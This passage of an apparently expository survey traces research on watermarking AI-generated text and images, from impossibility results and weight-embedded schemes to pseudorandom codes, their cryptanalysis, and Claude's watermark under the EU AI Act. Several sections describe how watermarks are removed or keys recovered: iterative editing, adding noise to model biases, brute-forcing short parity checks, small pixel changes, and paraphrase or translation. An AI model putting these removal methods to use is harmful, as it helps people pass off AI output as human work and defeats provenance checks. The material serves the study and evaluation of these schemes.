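Suppose a student repeatedly makes small changes to a watermarked essay and discards any that make it worse. Under the second assumption, the text eventually becomes close to a random choice from all the good essays on the subject. A detector with a low false positive rate flags few of those, so it almost certainly does not flag this one. The student does not need to know the key or even which scheme the provider used. The essay's meaning may change, but the student only needs an essay that would get the same grade.

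Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on text from Llama-2-7B, using much weaker models to make the changes. The attack lowered the green-list watermark's average score from 6.2 to 1.6 standard deviations above the level expected in unmarked text. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the originals to the altered versions. Zhang and colleagues expected better AI to help attackers further, partly because a more capable model could follow a prompt so restrictive that it allowed only one good answer, leaving no room for a watermark.

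*Sandcastles in the Storm*, by Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, challenged the assumptions experimentally. Every altered text in their tests kept traces of its origin after hundreds of edits, so the edits did not quickly produce an unrelated response. This weakens the claim that the theorem describes practical attacks. But a traceable text may still have lost its watermark, as the drop in scores on Llama-2-7B suggests.

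Another reply is that a watermark can be useful without being strong, as Zhang and colleagues themselves accepted. Weak watermarks can help developers keep AI-generated material out of training data, make cheating and misinformation harder, and trace exact copies, though they will not stop a determined attacker. Gunn and colleagues considered only attackers who want high-quality images but have weaker tools than the provider's, since anyone who could make equally good images would not need to remove a watermark. The attack in the impossibility proof also works with weaker tools, so the dispute is largely about how much effort removal takes in practice and how much it reduces quality.

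### A watermark in the model's weights

Someone who has a model's weights can remove a watermark applied during sampling without using any of these attacks. They can rewrite the sampling code to draw tokens from the model's original probabilities, without reducing quality. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) therefore embedded the watermark by altering the weights themselves.

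A language model's last layer gives each possible token a score, which includes a constant called a bias. Before releasing the model, the developer changes each bias by a small random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation ε. These numbers are the detection key. Suppose "big" has a probability of 60% and "large" 40%. If the developer raises the bias of "big" by 0.5 and lowers that of "large" by 0.5, the probability of "big" rises to about 80%. This watermark changes the model's output, so it is not undetectable.

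The detector adds up the key's numbers for the tokens in a text, counting each distinct token once. These numbers average zero in unmarked text. Marked text contains more of the favoured tokens, so its numbers average about ε² if the model has many plausible choices at each step. With ε = 0.5 and 100 distinct tokens, the total would be about 25, while totals for unmarked text typically fall within about 5 of zero. The model usually has fewer choices in real text, which weakens the signal.

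The robustness theorem treats the original model as having ideal quality and measures loss of quality by how far the biases move from their original values. It also assumes that the attacker does not know these values. To the attacker, each original value follows a bell curve centered on the published value, with standard deviation ε. Because the attacker does not know which way to move each bias, they must move the biases about √(n/log n) times as far as the developer did to cancel the watermark, where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For 50,000 tokens, this factor is around 60, ignoring constants.

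An attacker who had the original weights could restore them, and one who could train an equally good model would not need the watermarked one. Christ and colleagues cited the impossibility result as a reason to limit the attacker's knowledge. For detection from text, their proof also requires enough entropy and covers only attackers who change the last layer's biases. They argued informally that other changes would not help much, but left proving this to future work.

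They tested the scheme on two small open models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, with responses of about 300 tokens. On the smaller model, the detector caught at least 80% of marked responses when ε was 0.5 or more. A second language model rated text quality out of 100, and unmarked text averaged about 60. In the removal tests, the attacker added more random noise to the biases of OPT-6.7B:

- Noise as large as the watermark left detection above 80% when ε was at least 0.6.
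- Noise twice as large reduced quality to zero at ε = 1, while the detector still caught at least half the responses.
- Noise five times as large reduced quality almost to zero once ε reached 0.6, and detection often failed because the text was so repetitive that it contained few different tokens.

The theorem guarantees little for short texts with a weak watermark. At ε = 0.3, a text needs about 125 different tokens for the guarantee to be meaningful, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100.

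A later scheme addresses another weakness. Because the 2024 watermark always favours the same tokens, an attacker may be able to work out which they are. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, altered the last layer so that the favoured tokens depend on the meaning of the preceding text. A paraphrase tends to favour similar tokens, so it preserves more of the signal. Their detector measures how much more likely the text is under the marked model than under the original. They compared the two schemes on Llama-2-7B at a false positive rate of 1%:

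| Test | OpenStamp | 2024 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at similar text quality | at least 99.9% | about 87% |
| After paraphrasing | 90.7% | 72.4% |
| News text after instruction tuning | 100% | 96.5% |
| Answers to instructions after instruction tuning | 69.9% | 70.7% |

Developers commonly apply instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests, to open models. The last row shows that this can weaken both watermarks considerably even when no one is trying to remove them. OpenStamp also lacks the formal limit on false positives that Christ and colleagues proved for their detector. It requires the developer to keep the original last layer private, so it cannot mark models whose original weights are already public.

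### The joint survey

The evidence for Gunn's wider views on watermarking comes from papers he wrote with others. The broadest, *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), is a survey by 14 authors from universities, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, first released in November 2024 and revised in June 2025. *SoK* judges watermarks by six criteria: quality, false positives, robustness, resistance to forgery, the length of message they can carry, and the computation they require.

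They ranked undetectability above quality guarantees that cover only a single response, because a watermark could make an image model produce only excellent pictures of dogs without any single picture revealing the problem. They wanted the limit on false positives to hold for any fixed piece of content, because a limit on the average over typical content could still allow a detector that unfairly flags certain kinds of writing.

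Zhao and colleagues recommended using two detectors, as in Christ and Gunn's text scheme, because robustness and resistance to forgery conflict when one detector has to provide both. The first detector identifies AI-generated content and should still work after the content is edited. The second attributes exact content to a provider and should reject edited versions.

The survey called watermarking useful but "not a silver bullet". Even a fragile watermark can help, because most users will probably never try to remove it. Detectors that look for signs of AI in unmarked content cannot guarantee a false positive rate, and their measured rates are typically no lower than one in 1,000. Keeping a record of every output would require a lot of storage, threaten privacy and miss the outputs of open models. But the survey also listed open models as an unsolved problem for watermarking. As of June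 2025, nobody had built a practical text watermark from pseudorandom codes.

A watermark may also fail to prove who made something. With many schemes, a dishonest company could take a person's picture and construct a key that makes the picture appear marked. For some schemes, publishing a cryptographic commitment to the key in advance could prevent this. Watermarks can also threaten privacy. If a provider hides a user's ID in an image and the user posts the image from an anonymous account, anyone with access to the detector could identify the user. Undetectable watermarks make this tracking easier because the user cannot find the hidden ID.

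Zhao and colleagues argued that watermarking needs common standards, since otherwise each company can recognise only its own output. They suggested that setting them might take cooperation between companies, legislation and international agreements. They found existing laws vague about technical requirements. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to mark outputs in a machine-readable form, but leaves the practical details to later guidelines. They urged policymakers to consider the differences between schemes.

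California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, requires providers to offer public tools for detecting images, video and audio made by their models. According to the survey, existing schemes that let anyone verify a watermark without making forgery possible were either not strongly robust or too inefficient to be practical. Public tools could also give attackers the detector access that Lee and Chang later showed how to exploit.

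## Testing the codes, and the watermarks companies use, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Christ and Gunn proved that their pseudorandom codes survive errors that don't depend on the codewords. But real attackers can collect thousands of marked responses before deciding what to change, and they may be able to submit text to the detector.

A watermark that resists random edits may offer no protection against such an attacker. Suppose a model watermarks every response except those to watermarked prompts. Random edits work no better against this model than against an ordinary one, but a user can get unmarked text by pasting a marked response back in as a prompt. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) takes this example from Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, who had conjectured that Christ and Gunn's code resists attackers who have seen other codewords.

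Alrabiah and colleagues, including Christ and Gunn, proved the conjecture for a slightly modified code. With suitable parameters, the detector tolerates changes to any fraction of the bits below one half, even if the attacker has the encoding equations and chooses which bits to change.

The proof relies on the secrecy of the parity checks, the small groups of bits that the detector tests. Many more checks are consistent with the equations than the detector uses, and the attacker does not know which ones are in use. An attacker who knew them could defeat the detector by changing relatively few bits. Anyone else would have to break about half of all the possible checks, and Alrabiah and colleagues showed that this takes errors in nearly half the bits. The share of checks that hold depends almost entirely on how many bits are wrong, not on which ones.

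If the codeword carries a message, the limit falls to one quarter. A codeword for 0 and a codeword for 1 both look random, so they agree on about half their bits. An attacker can build a string that matches both codewords where they agree and matches each of them on half of the remaining bits. This string differs from each codeword in only a quarter of its bits, and the decoder cannot return both messages.

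### Attackers who can query the detector

To cover attackers with access to the detector, Alrabiah and colleagues compared real codes with an imaginary perfect one:

- Asked to encode a message, the perfect code returns a truly random string and records it with the message.
- Asked to decode a string, it checks whether the string is within a fixed distance of any recorded one. If so, it returns the message, and otherwise it reports failure.

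A real code is ideal if no efficient adversary who can make both kinds of request can distinguish it from the perfect code. This single definition covers pseudorandomness, robustness and false positives.

An ordinary pseudorandom code can fail this test by being too robust. If it sometimes decodes strings beyond the fixed distance, the decoder's outputs may leak information about the key. To prevent this, the encoder includes a random seed in each message and derives all its random choices from the seed, the message and the key. After decoding, the detector can rebuild the original codeword exactly and count how many bits differ. A tag computed with the key stops attackers from making strings that decode to messages the provider never encoded.

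This conversion needs no new assumption, and it works for error rates up to one quarter. It handles substitutions but not insertions or deletions. That suits image watermarks, because a diffusion model's latent has a fixed length, but it is a serious limitation for text.

### What standard cryptography cannot build

Any undetectable and robust text watermark contains a pseudorandom code. If someone asks the watermarked model for a random series of "apple" and "orange", its answers are codewords of that code. Any obstacle to building the codes is therefore an obstacle to building such watermarks.

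The known codes with a constant error rate rely on specialised assumptions such as the hardness of LPN. In *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025) asked whether such codes could be built from more general tools. A black-box construction uses a tool, such as an encryption scheme, only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. Its security proof, a black-box reduction, uses a supposed attacker in the same way to break the tool. Since neither depends on the tool's inner workings, the construction should also work with an idealised version of the tool.

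A simple black-box construction works if errors are rare enough. The encoder writes many blocks, each made of a random string and the output of a pseudorandom function on that string, and the detector looks for at least one undamaged block. If 10% of the bits are wrong, a 40-bit block survives about 1.5% of the time, but the random strings, at 20 bits each, start to repeat after about 1,000 blocks, which exposes the pattern. A 256-bit block avoids repeats but survives only about twice in a trillion attempts.

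Garg and colleagues proved that no cleverer black-box design can tolerate a constant rate of random errors. They started with a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are all independent and random, and showed that a code gains nothing from it:

1. The decoder makes only a limited number of queries with substantial probability. The encoder and decoder can store the answers to these in their shared key.
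2. Any other query depends closely on the exact string received. Errors make it very unlikely that the encoder and decoder ask the same one, so the decoder can make up the answer.
3. The result is a code that does not use the oracle at all. Such a code cannot be secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

The theorem extends to almost all generic cryptographic tools, including idealised forms of program obfuscation. It does not rule out codes based on LPN, because they use the equations themselves rather than using a tool only through its inputs and outputs. Flipping some of the noisy answers to a set of LPN equations still leaves noisy answers to the same equations, so the parity checks retain some signal. The theorem does not settle whether LPN is hard, but it explains why researchers keep returning to assumptions of this kind.

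### Codes from scrambled polynomials

In December 2025, Christ and colleagues introduced codes based on a different assumption in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*. They started with Reed–Solomon codes, in which a codeword lists the values of a polynomial at many points. The polynomial has a low degree, so a decoder can recover it even if many values are wrong. To disguise each codeword, the encoder reorders the positions, relabels the possible values at each position, and replaces a constant fraction of the values with random ones. The order and the labels stay the same for every codeword and form the detection key.

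The new codes address three weaknesses of earlier ones:

- **Faster attacks than cryptographers would like.** Earlier codes hide patterns that involve only about log n of a codeword's n bits, because errors would drown out larger ones. An attacker can try every pattern of that size in about n^(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. The new codes have no such small pattern, and no comparable attack on them is known.
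- **Insertions and deletions.** An earlier code by Golowich and Moitra could handle these, but the resulting text watermark needed unrealistically high entropy per word. The new encoder writes each value next to its position number, in binary. After an edit, many of these pairs survive nearly intact somewhere in the text. The detector lists the possible original values for each position and looks for a polynomial that fits enough of them.
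- **Attackers who know the key.** They could remove earlier watermarks with relatively few changes. The new decoder corrects any pattern of errors up to its limit, so knowing the key and having unlimited computing power do not help.

The text version groups several values under each position number to save space. It is the first undetectable text watermark proved to withstand a constant rate of edits chosen by an attacker when each token has only a constant amount of entropy. However, the guaranteed edit rate is roughly proportional to the seventh power of that entropy, so halving the entropy reduces the rate about 128-fold.

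A provider could publish the detection key for such a watermark without making it easier to remove, though anyone with the key could then recognise marked text. Preventing forgery requires a separate defence. The public check in Christ and Gunn's 2024 scheme fails once someone alters the signed passage. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models* (2026) introduced digital signatures that stay valid for text close to what the provider signed but cannot be forged for text far from anything it signed. The new scheme is undetectable and tolerates substitutions.

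The December 2025 construction relies on a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture. The conjecture is that the disguised codewords are pseudorandom for any linear code in which every small set of positions looks random on its own. Christ and colleagues showed that it follows from an existing conjecture about "permuted puzzles", which researchers had used to design private database searches. They also proved that, when each position has only a few possible values, a small number of codewords look random even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. But that number grows only logarithmically with the codeword's length, and a real attacker could collect many more.

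All three disguises are necessary, because leaving out any one makes some codes insecure. In 2024, Christ and Gunn had proposed an alternative to their LPN-based code, which was to shuffle the bits of an ordinary error-correcting code and add random errors, but they had little evidence that the result was pseudorandom. For binary codes of the kind the conjecture covers, their proposal is secure exactly when the conjecture is true. Relabelling adds no security for these codes, because an attacker can cancel it by adding pairs of codewords. With larger alphabets, the 2024 method would be insecure in general, and Christ and colleagues found an attack on it for Reed–Solomon codes.

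### Secure in theory, weak at practical sizes

A security proof of this kind shows that the work needed for an attack eventually grows faster than any polynomial as codewords get longer, but not how much work is needed at a particular length. The image watermark uses 16,384 bits, which in theory calls for parity checks of around 14 bits. If a quarter of the bits are wrong, 16,000 such checks give less than one extra success on average, while chance typically moves the count by about 63. Three-bit checks give about 1,000 extra successes, so the detector works well. But there are only about 700 billion possible sets of three bits, and a computer can try them all. Christ and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could use this method to recover the key of the most robust image watermark from marked images.

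Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, worked out the cost of attacks on the 2024 codes at realistic sizes. Cryptographers measure this in bits, with each extra bit doubling the work, and often aim for 128. The main results were:

- **Images:** security was below 46 bits for checks of three to seven bits. The formula for the intended level gives about 39 bits for three-bit checks, but about 86 for seven-bit checks.
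- **Text:** security was at most 75 bits for codewords of up to 131,072 bits, whatever the length of the checks.
- **Weak keys:** with the shortest checks, almost every key had a flaw that made the watermark easy to detect. The cause was the way the software generated keys, not the code itself.

They also removed the watermark from 67% of 100 test images while changing each pixel's colour values by at most 8 levels out of 255. With a limit of 16 levels, they removed it from 96%.

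The attacks assume that the attacker has the public encoding key. A provider could make these attacks harder by keeping that key secret, but that would not prevent the search through three-bit checks.

Wang and colleagues recommended longer checks and longer codewords. They also recommended a slower method of generating keys that makes weak keys extremely rare, and suggested changing the image software, which adds too little random noise to its codewords. But longer checks tolerate fewer errors, and 128-bit security would require codewords of more than 16 million bits. The longest model output they considered provides about one million bits, and the largest image latent about 65,000. They concluded that image watermarks might still be practical with weaker undetectability, while text watermarks based on these codes faced a more basic obstacle.

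### Trials of pseudorandom codes

The internet company Cloudflare had found the same trade-off. *An early look at cryptographic watermarks for AI-generated content* (2025) describes its experiments with Stable Diffusion and 1,000 prompts. Cloudflare's researchers used a fast method to recover the initial latent from each image and got 82% of the signs right on average.

The LPN-based code tolerated errors in up to 33% of the bits, but only with checks so short that the code was not strongly pseudorandom. None of the settings that seemed secure tolerated more than 5%. Recovering the latent already got 18% of the signs wrong, so those settings would usually fail even on an unedited image. Golowich and Moitra's code tolerated at most 1% with plausible security.

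A slower, more accurate method for recovering the latent, such as the one Gunn, Zhao and Song used, would help. Cloudflare also suggested that some applications might not need cryptographic undetectability. It released a demonstration but expected practical schemes to take time.

For text, Wang and colleagues implemented Christ and Gunn's scheme on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which they believed was its first implementation on a real language model. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random when raised. At 1.0 and 1.2, the detector could not find the watermark in 1,024-token responses. At 1.4, it found the watermark in 60% of responses, but the text often mixed languages. At 1.6 and above, the text was almost unreadable. The scheme divides each token into about 18 bits, and in ordinary prose most of those bits are too predictable to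 carry a signal.

### Claude's watermark

Google and Anthropic use a different design for the watermarks in their language models. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic places it in a family of methods that began with Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Aaronson gives the same history in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, and credits Christ, Gunn and Zamir with improving his scheme to achieve "true cryptographic indistinguishability".

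SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The program draws candidates according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In each round, it uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a pseudorandom score for every candidate, and the higher score wins. Before the scores are known, both candidates in a pair are equally likely to win, so the standard two-candidate version preserves each token's original probability. The detector recomputes the scores, which tend to be higher in watermarked text.

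Claude's watermark differs from Gunn's text schemes mainly in the source of its random numbers. Claude's numbers come from the key and a few preceding words, so repeated phrases might reveal the watermark, as in Aaronson's scheme. The 2023 scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir uses a much longer seed, and the 2024 scheme uses a fresh codeword. Both are proven undetectable to any efficient adversary, whereas Anthropic says only that readers cannot tell the difference.

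The short window makes Claude's watermark less fragile under edits than the 2023 scheme. Pseudorandom codes should in theory tolerate edits throughout a text, but in ordinary prose they went undetected in the DeepSeek trial.

### The EU rule and the detector

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's marking requirement, Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems. Anthropic was one of about 190 signatories to a code of practice on how to meet the requirement. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. Users cannot turn it off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

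Aaronson writes that OpenAI's leaders decided against using his watermark mainly because they feared that customers would switch to a competitor without one. The law may have removed much of that risk, because it covers every provider in the European market.

Anthropic's detector was still in private preview in early December 2026, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Aaronson had expected anyone to be able to use it, but access was limited to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, researchers and educational institutions, and to some businesses that need it to comply with the Act. Most people could not test a text themselves, as Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

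The technology blogger John Gruber argued that the watermark corrupts the writing. Aaronson replied that the model already chose its words at random, and that pseudorandom choices look no different to the user. Google found evidence that supports him on quality. When it used SynthID-Text for some Gemini users, ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

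A stronger objection, which Aaronson acknowledges, is that users can remove the watermark by translating the text, paraphrasing it with an open model, or using the emoji attack. The signal is also weak in short or factual passages and in much computer code.

A detected watermark can also mislead people about who wrote a text. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, warned that the watermark could appear in human writing that Claude had edited. Anthropic says that light proofreading may leave too little signal to detect, but that people cannot tell from the watermark whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A teacher who found the watermark in an essay would know that Claude was probably involved, but not whether the student wrote the first draft.
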